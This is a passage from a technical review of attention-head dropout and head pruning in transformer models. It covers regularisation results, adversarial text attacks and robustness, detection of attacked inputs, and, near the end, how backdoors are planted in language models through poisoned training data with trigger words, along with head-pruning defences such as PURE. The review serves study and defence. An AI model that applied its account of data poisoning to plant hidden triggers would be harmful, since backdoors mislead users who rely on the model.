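Head dropout also made the translation models easier to prune. Zhou and colleagues masked the most important head in each layer, one layer at a time, and averaged the loss in BLEU. For encoder-decoder heads, the average loss was 1.05 in the ordinary model and 0.70 in the model trained with scheduled head dropout. The second model therefore still scored about 28.7 with one of these heads masked, as much as the ordinary model with all its heads. The losses also shrank for encoder heads, from 0.47 to 0.28, and for decoder self-attention heads, from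 0.32 to 0.25. When they removed many heads in order of gradient score, the models trained with head dropout kept more of their quality.

### Does inequality among heads cause the loss?

Zhou and colleagues assume that a model does worse when a few heads dominate it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, make the same claim and suggest that the inequality arises because some heads happen to get more updates early in training. The model then relies on those heads more, so they get further updates at the expense of the rest. They compare the result to a footballer who favours the right foot until the left one limits their whole game.

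The HeadMask method switches off 18 of a translation model's 144 heads for each batch. One version picks the 18 at random. The other picks those with the highest gradient scores, so that the weaker heads receive more training. The second version needs an extra forward and backward pass per batch to compute the scores, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

If inequality holds a model back, as claimed, the version that evens out the heads more should translate better. Sun and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of the importance scores, which random masking cut by about half. But masking also lowered the average score, and scaling down a set of numbers reduces its variance. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this. The table gives this relative spread for translation into English, calculated from their figures.

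| Source language | BLEU: none / random / important masked | Relative spread: none / random / important masked |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (mean of three test sets) | 44.4 / 45.1 / 44.8 | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.16 |
| Romanian | 32.2 / 32.9 / 33.0 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.23 |
| Vietnamese | 26.5 / 26.9 / 26.4 | 0.56 / 0.47 / 0.20 |
| Turkish | 17.3 / 17.6 / 17.5 | 0.50 / 0.41 / 0.16 |

Masking important heads made the heads far more equal than random masking did, reducing the relative spread by 51% to 68%, compared with 9% to 20%. Yet random masking gave better translations on eight of nine test sets, which covered translation both into and out of English. The exception was Romanian to English, where masking important heads scored 0.1 BLEU higher. For Vietnamese, masking important heads gave slightly worse translations than no masking in both directions.

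These results count against inequality as the main cause of the loss, though they don't rule it out. A model that always trains without its 18 best heads is badly prepared for inference, when all of them return, and this harm could hide a real benefit from greater equality. Sun and colleagues suggest that the method is too harsh. The evidence is also thin, because some of the differences between the two versions are under 0.1 BLEU and there are no repeated runs or significance tests. Still, the table shows that random masking helped while leaving the heads nearly as unequal as before, so most of its benefit probably comes from something other than greater equality.

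### HeadDrop and heads that fall silent

A second test, in *Enhancing Monotonic Multihead Attention for Streaming ASR* (Inaguma, Mimura and Kawahara, 2020), used a speech recognition system that transcribes while a person is still speaking. Each encoder-decoder head scans the recording from left to right and stops where it detects the next token. The system can't write the token until every head has stopped, so one head that detects nothing delays the output.

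In the basic system only some of the heads learned to do this, so Inaguma and colleagues introduced HeadDrop, head dropout at the high rate of 0.5. They measured boundary coverage, the number of stopping points that the average head finds as a percentage of the tokens in the text. They also measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. The table gives error rates for clear and difficult recordings.

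| Encoder-decoder heads | Errors without HeadDrop | Errors with HeadDrop | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in each of 6 layers | 8.6% / 16.5% | 3.7% / 11.4% | 67.4% | 60.6% |
| 4 in each of the top 4 layers | 4.7% / 12.6% | 3.9% / 10.8% | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| 4 in each of the top 2 layers | 3.6% / 10.8% | 4.1% / 11.3% | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| 1 in each of 6 layers | 4.9% / 11.7% | 3.7% / 10.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

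HeadDrop doesn't seem to work by getting every head to function, because coverage and accuracy didn't improve together. In the full system, errors on clear recordings fell by more than half while coverage got worse. With heads in only the top two layers, coverage improved but errors increased. HeadDrop also reduced errors when each layer had a single head, where the work couldn't be divided among heads in the same layer.

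The large gain in the full system probably has a more specific cause. Inaguma and colleagues point out that a head that has not learned to find boundaries tends to output zeros at inference but not in training. HeadDrop replaces half of the head outputs with zeros throughout training, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. If this is right, the drop from 8.6% to 3.7% is weak evidence about ordinary attention heads, which always output something.

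HeadDrop alone did not make the full system usable for live speech, because in every recording at least one head missed a boundary and held up the output. Inaguma and colleagues got the best results by also deleting the encoder-decoder heads from the lower layers, widening the stretch of sound each head attends to, and forcing late heads to stop. With those changes, 84.5% of recordings met their condition for uninterrupted output.

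### Stochastic head removal and the ensemble explanation

Zhang and colleagues started from a different observation, that many heads in trained speech models gave nearly all their attention to the position they were updating and so moved almost no information between positions. Deleting such heads and retraining from scratch sometimes improved accuracy slightly, but finding the best set to delete took too long, so the researchers removed heads at random during training instead.

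Zhang and colleagues' results are the best evidence that head dropout improves accuracy, because they cover four datasets and include repeated runs. On telephone calls, they trained an ordinary transformer from three random starting points. Removing each head with a probability of 1/8 lowered the average word error rate from 9.1% to 8.7% on one test set and from 18.1% to 17.0% on another. On meetings, a Conformer, which adds convolution layers to pick up short-range patterns, improved from 25.8% to 24.2%. The gain on Mandarin speech was only 0.2 points. Drop rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best. They suggest choosing the rate on development data in future, so the results for the best rate may slightly overstate the benefit.

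They explain the gain as an ensemble effect. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, so their separate mistakes partly cancel out. Each pattern of masked heads defines a smaller network, and an encoder with 48 heads has 2⁴⁸ such patterns, about 280 trillion. On this view, the full network acts as the average of them all. This is exactly true for one layer's attention sum, because the masked sums, scaled by $1/(1-p)$, average out to the full sum, but it is only an approximation for the whole model, since later layers don't respond in proportion to their input. One could test this directly by running the trained model many times with random masks and comparing the averaged predictions with the full network's.

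They also found that random removal made the attention patterns of heads in the same layer more alike, which fits this explanation poorly because an ensemble needs members that make different mistakes. Networks that share weights may also be too similar to form a good ensemble. *ShellElastic* (2026) trains five networks of different widths inside one model, and no fixed weighting of their predictions beat the widest network alone. This evidence is indirect, because the narrower networks were also weaker and were not defined by random masks.

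The co-adaptation explanation predicts this growing similarity. In the two-head example above, dropout makes the heads contribute equal amounts because each has to stand in for the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every head learns the essential pattern and adds something of its own. The same measurement could mean that the heads duplicate one another more, which would also explain why models trained with head dropout are easier to prune. Heads with similar attention patterns can still pass on different values, so the patterns alone don't show how much the heads duplicate one another.

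The results are also consistent with reduced overfitting. The Conformer trained with random head removal had a higher training loss in every epoch but made fewer errors on new recordings. All four speech datasets are small by current standards, at 81 to 260 hours, and the models went through them 50 to 100 times.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of large language models have less reason to use head dropout, because a model that sees each text only once is unlikely to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested this for ordinary dropout by pretraining BERT and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout did better at predicting text, on grammar tests and at question answering, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout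 only in the first 35% of training was worse than not using it at all, a result similar to the failure of DropHead's falling schedule.

Liu and colleagues did not test head dropout. Its effect on overfitting should matter just as little in pretraining, but it might still be worth a small loss of accuracy to a developer who plans to prune the model afterwards. Head dropout suits fine-tuning better, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues turned ordinary dropout back on when they fine-tuned for question answering. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), for example, applies head dropout to large language models while training them to refuse harmful requests.

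Other recent methods regularise attention without switching off whole heads. *AttentionDrop* (2025) randomly sets some of a head's highest attention scores to zero before the softmax. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, replace random masks with penalties on the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, and test them on images, video and audio.

The most similar method at larger scale, *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), trains models of three sizes inside one set of weights. It starts from a reasoning model with 12 billion parameters and randomly assigns each training example to a size of 12, 9 or 6 billion. For the smaller sizes, it can mask attention heads, neurons and other parts in a fixed order, starting with the least important. Unlike head dropout, which is meant to make every head dispensable, this method concentrates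 the essential work in the parts ranked most important.

Training with missing parts made the full model less accurate. The full 12-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when each size got a third of the examples in the long-text phase of training, and 75.8% when the full model got half. A successor, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), can also rank and mask heads, but its three models, with 12, 23 and 30 billion parameters, all keep the same 32 attention heads. They differ in the length of the token vectors and the width of the feed-forward parts.

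### Missing heads and altered inputs

Sun and colleagues call their models "more robust", and Zhou and colleagues write about robustness to pruning. Both mean that the model still works when some of its heads are missing. Neither group tested its models on text that an attacker had altered to cause errors.

Accuracy with masked heads does not show how accurate a model will be under attack. When a head is missing, the other heads can supply the same information because the input is still correct, whereas an attacker who changes a word gives every head misleading input. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) found that altered texts often draw attention to words that are irrelevant to the task. The model could classify an altered text correctly when it used the attention from the original text. Having several heads that do the same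 job gives no protection if the altered word misleads all of them, and head dropout could make this more likely by making heads more alike.

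## Head removal and adversarial inputs

A model with fewer heads can be easier or harder to fool than the full model, depending on how one chooses the heads to remove. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*. When they removed parts of BERT at random, accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, but accuracy under attack fell by a third to a half. When they chose the parts with attacks in mind, accuracy under attack rose, on one dataset to more than five times the full model's. Their method, EarlyRobust, removes heads and feed-forward neurons together, so it doesn't show what removing heads alone would do, and very few later studies test that.

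### The attacks

Xi and colleagues attacked each model with three programs. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the model's decision and replaces them with synonyms. TextBugger also misspells words, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the sentence. All three query the model repeatedly, changing the text until the prediction flips or they run out of options. TextFooler needed an average of 922 queries per IMDB film review against an ordinary BERT, and 123 per sentence from SST-2, another film review dataset.

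### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers the loss on texts as they are. Adversarial training first looks for the small change to each input that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\bigl(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer, $\delta$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for its maximum size. Words can't change gradually, so $\delta$ alters the token vectors instead. The changes in training therefore differ from the test attacks, which replace or misspell whole words.

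No formula gives the worst $\delta$, so the program approaches it in steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves a fixed distance $\eta$ in that direction:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_k + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If $g$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a step of 0.01 adds (0.006, 0.008) to $\delta$. The projection $\Pi$ shrinks $\delta$ if $\delta$ exceeds the limit. Every step takes another forward and backward pass, which makes adversarial training slow. On three datasets, ordinary fine-tuning was 7 to 10 times as fast as training with PGD.

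### How EarlyRobust chooses what to remove

EarlyRobust uses adversarial training only to decide which parts to remove:

1. The program multiplies every head's output and every feed-forward neuron by its own learnable coefficient.
2. It trains the weights and the coefficients together on attacked inputs, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients.
3. Every twentieth of an epoch, it lists the parts it would remove at that point. It stops when the lists of heads and of neurons have both changed by less than a set threshold five times in a row.
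4. It removes the sixth of all heads with the smallest coefficients, but leaves at least one head in each layer. It also removes the 20% to 40% of neurons with the smallest coefficients, depending on the dataset.
5. It resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tunes the smaller model on unmodified text for ten epochs.

With $c_h$ for the coefficients of the heads and $c_j$ for those of the neurons, the second step minimises

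$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,c) + \lambda_H\sum_h |c_h| + \lambda_F\sum_j |c_j|$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked inputs. The two sums are L1 penalties. They push every coefficient towards 0 equally hard, however small it already is, so a coefficient stays large only if shrinking it would raise the loss under attack. The penalties also have a useful slope, unlike the count of open gates in the method of Voita and colleagues, so the coefficients need no randomness.

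The search is short because the lists typically settle after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The threshold of 0.1 is fairly loose, though. If it means a tenth of BERT's 144 heads, as many as 7 of the 24 heads due for removal could still change between two checks.

In the last step, the program discards the weights trained on adversarial inputs and keeps only the list of removed parts. The final model never trains on such inputs, so any gain in robustness has to come from that list.

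### Accuracy under attack

The table compares clean accuracy with accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Like EarlyRobust, the 2021 method EarlyBERT removes heads and neurons early in training, but it has no adversarial objective. Xi and colleagues had it remove the same share of heads and neurons as EarlyRobust. FreeLB is a variant of PGD training that needs less computation. AG News is a dataset of news articles for topic classification.

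| Model | IMDB: clean / attacked | SST-2: clean / attacked | AG News: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% / 11.8% | 92.2% / 17.9% | 94.6% / 28.6% |
| EarlyBERT | 91.9% / 3.4% | 92.3% / 13.4% | 94.5% / 32.8% |
| Full BERT, PGD | 93.2% / 30.2% | 93.2% / 18.1% | 95.0% / 36.8% |
| Full BERT, FreeLB | 93.2% / 35.0% | 91.7% / 29.4% | 95.0% / 34.8% |
| EarlyRobust | 91.8% / 63.8% | 92.8% / 28.8% | 94.4% / 41.0% |

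Pruning without an adversarial objective made BERT easier to fool on IMDB and SST-2, though clean accuracy barely changed. On AG News, however, EarlyBERT did 4.2 points better under attack than the full model. Only 500 articles were attacked, so the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that such pruning always makes a model more vulnerable.

The IMDB result is an outlier. EarlyRobust gained 52 points over ordinary fine-tuning there, but 11 on SST-2, 12 on AG News, 13 on a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question, and 8 on one for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

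Xi and colleagues say that EarlyRobust achieves the best robustness on IMDB and AG News, but on AG News it was best under only two of the three attacks. Under the third, TextBugger, PGD training reached 56.4% and EarlyRobust 50.0%. On SST-2, FreeLB was slightly better than EarlyRobust under all three attacks. The clearest advantage of EarlyRobust over adversarial training is speed. On IMDB it trained 12.6 times as fast as PGD, and also faster than ordinary fine-tuning of the full BERT, because the pruned model is smaller.

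### Random, ordinary and adversarial selection

Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. All the models in the next table lose heads and neurons and then get ordinary fine-tuning, so they differ only in which parts of the method are missing.

| How the program chose the parts | IMDB: clean / attacked | SST-2: clean / attacked | AG News: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
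| EarlyRobust | 91.8% / 63.8% | 92.8% / 28.8% | 94.4% / 41.0% |
| Without attacked inputs | 92.0% / 6.4% | 92.2% / 13.9% | 94.6% / 31.0% |
| Without the L1 penalty | 87.5% / 31.2% | 91.3% / 8.5% | 92.5% / 31.2% |
| At random | 91.1% / 6.2% | 90.9% / 9.1% | 94.0% / 19.4% |

Compared with the full model, random removal lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but lowered accuracy under attack by 6 to 9 points. Testing only clean accuracy would therefore hide how much the choice of parts matters under attack. On IMDB, using attacked inputs in the search raised accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 63.8%.

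The pretrained weights are just as necessary. When Xi and colleagues kept EarlyRobust's list of parts but started from random weights, accuracy under attack was below 1% on all three datasets. They also tried the reverse, putting the removed parts back with random weights. That model scored 4.0% under attack on IMDB but 36.6% on AG News, more than the ordinary full BERT. This result is hard to interpret because the parts with random weights may themselves lower the score.

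### How much can go, and how much of it is heads

Removing more heads and neurons gradually lowers clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack first rises and then falls sharply. Xi and colleagues recommend removing a sixth to a quarter of the heads (24 to 36 in BERT) and 20% to 40% of the neurons. Michel and colleagues could remove about 40% of BERT's heads before clean accuracy dropped sharply. Robustness may therefore drop at a smaller share of removed heads than clean accuracy does, although the two experiments used different tasks and only one of them removed neurons. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a similar rise and fall in earlier work on other networks.

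No accuracy in the tables comes from a model that lost only heads, and most of the removed weights were in the feed-forward layers. BERT has about 28 million attention parameters and 57 million feed-forward parameters, so removing a sixth of the heads removes 4.7 million parameters, while removing 40% of the neurons removes 22.6 million. By this count, heads made up 17% of what EarlyRobust removed on IMDB, 22% on SST-2 and 29% on AG News. The gains could come mostly from removing neurons, mostly from removing heads, or from the combination.

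The heads and neurons that EarlyRobust removes also differ between datasets. On SST-2, it removed heads mainly from the lower layers and neurons mainly from the upper ones, but the pattern was quite different on the other datasets. A selection of heads that makes a model robust on one task may therefore not help on another.

### Why clean accuracy hides the damage

Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, give a mathematical reason why pruning can do more harm on corrupted inputs than on clean ones. Training ends near a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is close to zero. If removal changes the weights by $\delta$, the clean loss rises by only about

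$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_c\,\delta$$

where $H_c$ describes how the clean loss curves. The model isn't at a minimum of the loss on corrupted inputs, so that loss changes by about

$$g_n^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_n\,\delta$$

where $g_n$ is its slope and $H_n$ its curvature. Suppose there is a single weight, both curvatures and the slope are 1, and removal changes the weight by 0.1. The clean loss rises by 0.005 and the corrupted loss by 0.105, which is 21 times as much.

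The result depends on the sign of the first term. Gabetni and colleagues assume that it is not negative, and they measured positive values on two datasets of corrupted images when removing heads from an image classifier with a gradient-based method. But choosing $\delta$ based on the corrupted loss can make the term negative, so that removing heads lowers that loss. EarlyRobust chooses heads in a similar way, using attacked inputs. The formula describes this method only roughly, because removing a whole head is not a small change and EarlyRobust retrains the model afterwards.

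Another danger, described by Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, is that a network is easy to prune when a few of its neurons have most of the weight, but those neurons also amplify small changes to the input. For example, if a layer has four inputs and four neurons, and all 16 weights are 0.5, changing every input by 0.01 moves each neuron by 0.02. If one neuron instead has four weights of 1 and all the other weights are 0, the sum of squared weights is the same and the other three neurons can be removed, but the same input change moves the remaining neuron by 0.04.

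Barsbey and colleagues confirmed the effect in several kinds of image network, including transformers, and it persisted under adversarial training. They studied neurons, filters and low-rank matrices, not heads. They also found that fine-tuning after pruning can increase the vulnerability, which seems to conflict with EarlyRobust's results. The results may differ because EarlyRobust applies its penalty for only a fraction of an epoch and then resets the weights, so the final weights never become concentrated in this way.

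### Pruned image networks

Older experiments on images give mixed results on whether ordinary pruning improves adversarial robustness. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed filters from convolutional networks and fine-tuned them on clean images. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, accuracy rose by 3.7 points in one network and 0.6 in another, but fell by 2.2 in a third. They attribute the gains to pruning acting as a form of regularisation.

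*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that pruning filters had little effect on adversarial robustness. The study generated adversarial images using the unpruned network, then tested the pruned network on them. This should favour the pruned network, because the attack wasn't designed for it, so the lack of a clear gain counts somewhat against pruning as a defence. For vision transformers, *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) found that attacks were less effective at high sparsity, but concluded that compressed models offer little security overall.

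### Direct tests on heads

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 remove attention heads and then attack the model. In the clearest experiment, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a tiny transformer with two heads and 1,218 parameters to spot a repeated token. Removing either head alone did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so the usual test would classify both as redundant.

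Zhang and colleagues compared two attention heads on a task that depends on finding a repeated token. The first head's gradient was about 50,000 times smaller than the second's, so pruning by gradient would remove the first. They instead calculated how far each head's attention could move when the input changes slightly. The first head's attention changed with the input, while the second's hardly moved. They kept the first head because finding the repeated token requires attention that responds to the input.

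Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 random starting points. Under a PGD attack, the models averaged 84.5% accuracy when they kept the head chosen by their method and 78.5% when they kept the one with the larger gradient. The two methods chose different heads in only 8 of the 20 models, and in those the gap averaged 15 points. The accuracies listed for individual models are all multiples of 10%, so each model may have been tested on only ten inputs. The experiment shows that two heads can look equally dispensable on clean inputs and still differ under attack. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in a real language model.

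A head that barely responds to the input can be the better one to keep. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They moved parts of this robust model into an ordinary CLIP one by one. The layer that turns the picture into vectors raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, and further parts added little. In the robust model, this block gave nearly the same output for random photographs as for a plain white image (cosine similarity 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP). Nie and colleagues suggest that ignoring fine detail at this stage keeps the attack from spreading to later layers. They replaced whole blocks, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the block's heads are necessary, but it suggests that removing heads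 from the first layer of a robust CLIP is risky.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) is one of two studies of language models that come closer to practical use. It looks for heads in toxicity classifiers whose removal lowers the loss on attacked texts, and sets the outputs of the worst ones to zero without retraining. It compares this method with adversarial training and with adding more varied training data, measuring both the accuracy regained under attack and the accuracy lost on clean texts. The comparison is fair only if the attacker can also target the masked model.

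*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives language models several worked examples in the prompt, one of them corrupted. Some attention heads, called "vulnerability heads", attend heavily to certain positions and react strongly to corruption there. Masking them improved performance and made the damage depend somewhat less on the position of the corrupted example. The corrupted examples were not chosen to be as harmful as possible, so they are not attacks.

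Masking a few vulnerable heads will help less if an attack misleads many heads at once. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds that many heads in vision transformers attend to overlapping regions of an image. Shuffling the attention patterns among heads while building an attack made the attack work better on other models. The paper concludes that attacks exploit information that redundant heads share, not specific heads. If so, removing some redundant heads leaves others that the same attack can fool.

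### Using head masks to detect attacks

Head masks can also help to recognise an attacked input. Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, find a separate mask for every text, on the idea that an attacked text may reach its answer through different heads than an ordinary one. The model's own weights stay fixed. The program gives each of BERT's 144 heads an adjustable number $p$ and turns it into a gate:

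$$g = \frac{p^6}{p^6 + (1-p)^6}$$

The sixth powers push the gate towards 0 or 1, so a $p$ of 0.6 gives a gate of 0.92 and a $p$ of 0.4 gives 0.08. The program adjusts the gates for ten rounds to make the model's prediction for this text as confident as possible. It then keeps the heads whose gates are at least 80% of the largest one. If the masked model gives a different answer from the full model, the program lowers that threshold. For most texts, only 20 to 40 heads remain.

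A small classifier called AdvNet then decides whether the text is genuine. Its inputs include the 144 values of $p$ and the model's answer after the program has flipped the mask in the middle third of the layers, switching active heads off and inactive ones on. This flip was more likely to change the answer for attacked texts than for genuine ones. AdvNet also uses predictions from extra classifiers that Biju and colleagues attached to the earlier layers.

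In tests on ten datasets with 11 kinds of attack, AdvNet was right 83% of the time on average, ranging from 73% to 92%, and beat the best existing detector by an average of 7.5 points. The values of $p$ were the most useful input. AdvNet averaged 77% with only those values, compared with 63% with only the flipped mask and 60% with only the extra classifiers.

The detector did worse with less training data. When Biju and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the attack types, it averaged 62% on the others. It did equally badly on a test set that included the types it had trained on, so the main cause was probably the smaller number of training examples rather than the novelty of the attacks.

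Real use would be harder than this test. BERT had classified every genuine text in the test correctly, so the results don't show whether AdvNet would mistake an ordinary BERT error for an attack. The attacks targeted only BERT, but an attacker who knew about AdvNet could try to fool both. Computing a mask also takes repeated forward and backward passes for every text. BERT remains as easy to fool as before.

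### Hydra Ensembles

Gabetni and colleagues use head removal to get better estimates of a model's uncertainty. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of separate models, but this multiplies the cost. Their method, Hydra Ensembles, builds three models from one:

1. It makes three copies of a trained transformer and removes different heads from each.
2. It fine-tunes each copy separately, or skips this step if training is too expensive.
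3. It puts the remaining heads of all three copies side by side in one network, where each copy's heads read only that copy's vectors. It averages the three feed-forward networks into one.
4. It runs the merged network once to get the predictions of all three copies.

An important test is whether the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of things not in its training data. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model is more confident about a random familiar input than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares two ways of choosing heads, one based on gradients and one that also uses a sample of unfamiliar inputs.

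| Model | Image classifier: accuracy / AUROC | BERT on SST-2: accuracy / AUROC | CLIP without retraining: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80.7% / 84.4% | 92.6% / 70.2% | 73.7% / 70.8% |
| One pruned model, gradients | 80.7% / 84.4% | 92.4% / 71.0% | 60.8% / 67.4% |
| One pruned model, unfamiliar inputs | 80.2% / 85.7% | 92.8% / 75.0% | 71.9% / 76.9% |
| Hydra Ensembles, unfamiliar inputs | 80.9% / 86.3% | 92.6% / 77.6% | 74.0% / 76.8% |

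Most of the improvement comes from the choice of heads, not from combining three models. A single pruned model achieves about two thirds of the gain in AUROC on the image classifier and on BERT, and all of it on CLIP. As with EarlyRobust, it helped to choose the parts using the kind of input the model would later handle. Combining the models did restore CLIP's accuracy, which a single pruned model had lost.

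Gabetni and colleagues report that the merged image classifier, Hydra Ensembles, takes only 1.07 times as long to run as the full model. This figure is probably too favourable, because the full model may have been running on slower attention code. In the same test, removing a third of the heads from a single model cut its running time by 43%, more than the maximum of one third that the ceiling formula allows. Hydra Ensembles took 1.9 times as long as this pruned model and, with 32-bit numbers, 2.6 times as long as the full model.

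Better AUROC on unfamiliar inputs does not imply better accuracy under attack. The unfamiliar inputs are ordinary pictures and texts from other sources, whereas an attacker can search for an input that makes all three copies confident in the same wrong answer. Such an input may be easier to find for these copies than for three separately trained models, because the copies come from one pretrained model and share their feed-forward weights.

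## Removing heads to disable backdoors

An attacker who controls part of a model's training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf". Removing attention heads can weaken a backdoor in a text classifier even if the user doesn't know the trigger, but it seldom eliminates it. When the trigger is a grammatical pattern or a writing style, the best results from removing heads are hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning with a higher learning rate achieves.

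### The threat and the defence

*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) considers a user who downloads a backdoored model from a public site and fine-tunes it. To create the backdoor, the attacker inserted a trigger into some training texts, changed their labels to a target label, and trained the model on these texts mixed with normal ones. A film review classifier might learn to label any review containing "cf" as positive. The user's own texts almost never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them leaves the backdoor largely intact, and accuracy on clean texts looks normal.

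The user has clean texts but doesn't know the trigger or the target label, and has no trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Removing heads can help this user if three assumptions hold:

- The trigger works through particular heads.
- Those heads do little on clean text, so the user can find them without the trigger.
- The model stays accurate on clean text after losing them.

### Attention that drifts to the trigger

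The idea comes from Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers, about half of them with backdoors, and looked for heads in which many tokens put their largest attention weight on the same token. In one review, such a head focused on "brilliant", but when they inserted the trigger "entirely", it focused on "entirely" instead. They call this attention focus drifting.

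In 80% to 93% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset, at least one head's attention drifted from a separator, such as a comma or full stop, to the trigger, compared with at most 1% of the clean models. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that inserts thousands of neutral words into clean texts, keeps the words that change the model's answers, and checks whether attention drifts to them. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly.

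Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads to test whether they cause the wrong answers. Accuracy on texts with the trigger rose by 22 to 32 points from near zero, so the pruned models still got about two thirds or more of these texts wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right. They don't report clean accuracy after pruning, so part of the gain could come from general damage that makes the answers more random. They also zeroed each head's share of the residual connection, which is harsher than ordinary masking. They used the known trigger to choose the heads, and they present the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not as a defence.

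An attack described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that attention to the trigger matters. The attack trains some heads to put all their attention on the trigger, and the backdoor then works when the attacker alters only 1% of the training texts.

### The flip rate of an unpoisoned model

The usual measure of a backdoor in a sentiment classifier is the label flip rate, the percentage of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classifies as positive. Even a perfect defence would not bring this rate to zero, because an unpoisoned model also misclassifies some negative reviews.

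Some triggers cause extra mistakes by changing what the text means. With a syntactic trigger, the attacker uses a program to rewrite each sentence to fit a grammatical pattern, such as starting with a subordinate clause. With a style trigger, the program rewrites sentences to sound like the Bible. Either rewrite can remove the words that made a review negative.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an unpoisoned BERT on the SST-2 film reviews and measured flip rates of 8.3% for rare words, 25.5% for the syntactic trigger and 17.8% for the style trigger. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) had reported almost the same rates for rare words (8.9%) and syntax (25.5%) on the same dataset, but 80% for Bible style. The reason for this gap is unclear, but the rewritten texts may have differed in quality.

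Shen and colleagues recommend subtracting the unpoisoned model's flip rate from the poisoned model's to measure the backdoor's effect. Their poisoned BERT flipped 98.2% of the texts with the syntactic trigger, and 72.7 points of that were due to the backdoor. With the Bible style it flipped 94.7%, but only 14.7 points were due to the backdoor.

### PURE

Zhao and colleagues call their defence PURE. In the last layer of a backdoored BERT, they measured attention from the marker that opens every text, because BERT classifies a text using that marker's vector. The trigger "bb" received more than 90% of this attention in five of the layer's 12 heads. On clean texts, several of these five heads spread their attention almost evenly.

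PURE therefore looks for heads with evenly spread attention. If the marker gives the $n$ tokens of a text the weights $a_1$ to $a_n$, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

With four tokens, the variance is 0 if each gets a weight of 0.25, and 0.25 if one token gets all the attention. The method has four steps:

1. The user fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean texts.
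2. The program computes each head's average variance on other clean texts.
3. It removes heads one by one, starting with the lowest variance, until clean accuracy falls below 85%.
4. It goes back to the downloaded weights, removes the same heads, and fine-tunes again with a penalty on concentrated attention.

The penalty is there because a head can be useful on clean text and still respond to the trigger. One head focused on "bad" in a clean review but switched to "bb" when that word was present. With $a_{l,h}$ for the marker's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, the last step minimises

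$$L + \mu\sum_{l}\lambda_l\sum_{h}\|a_{l,h}\|_2$$

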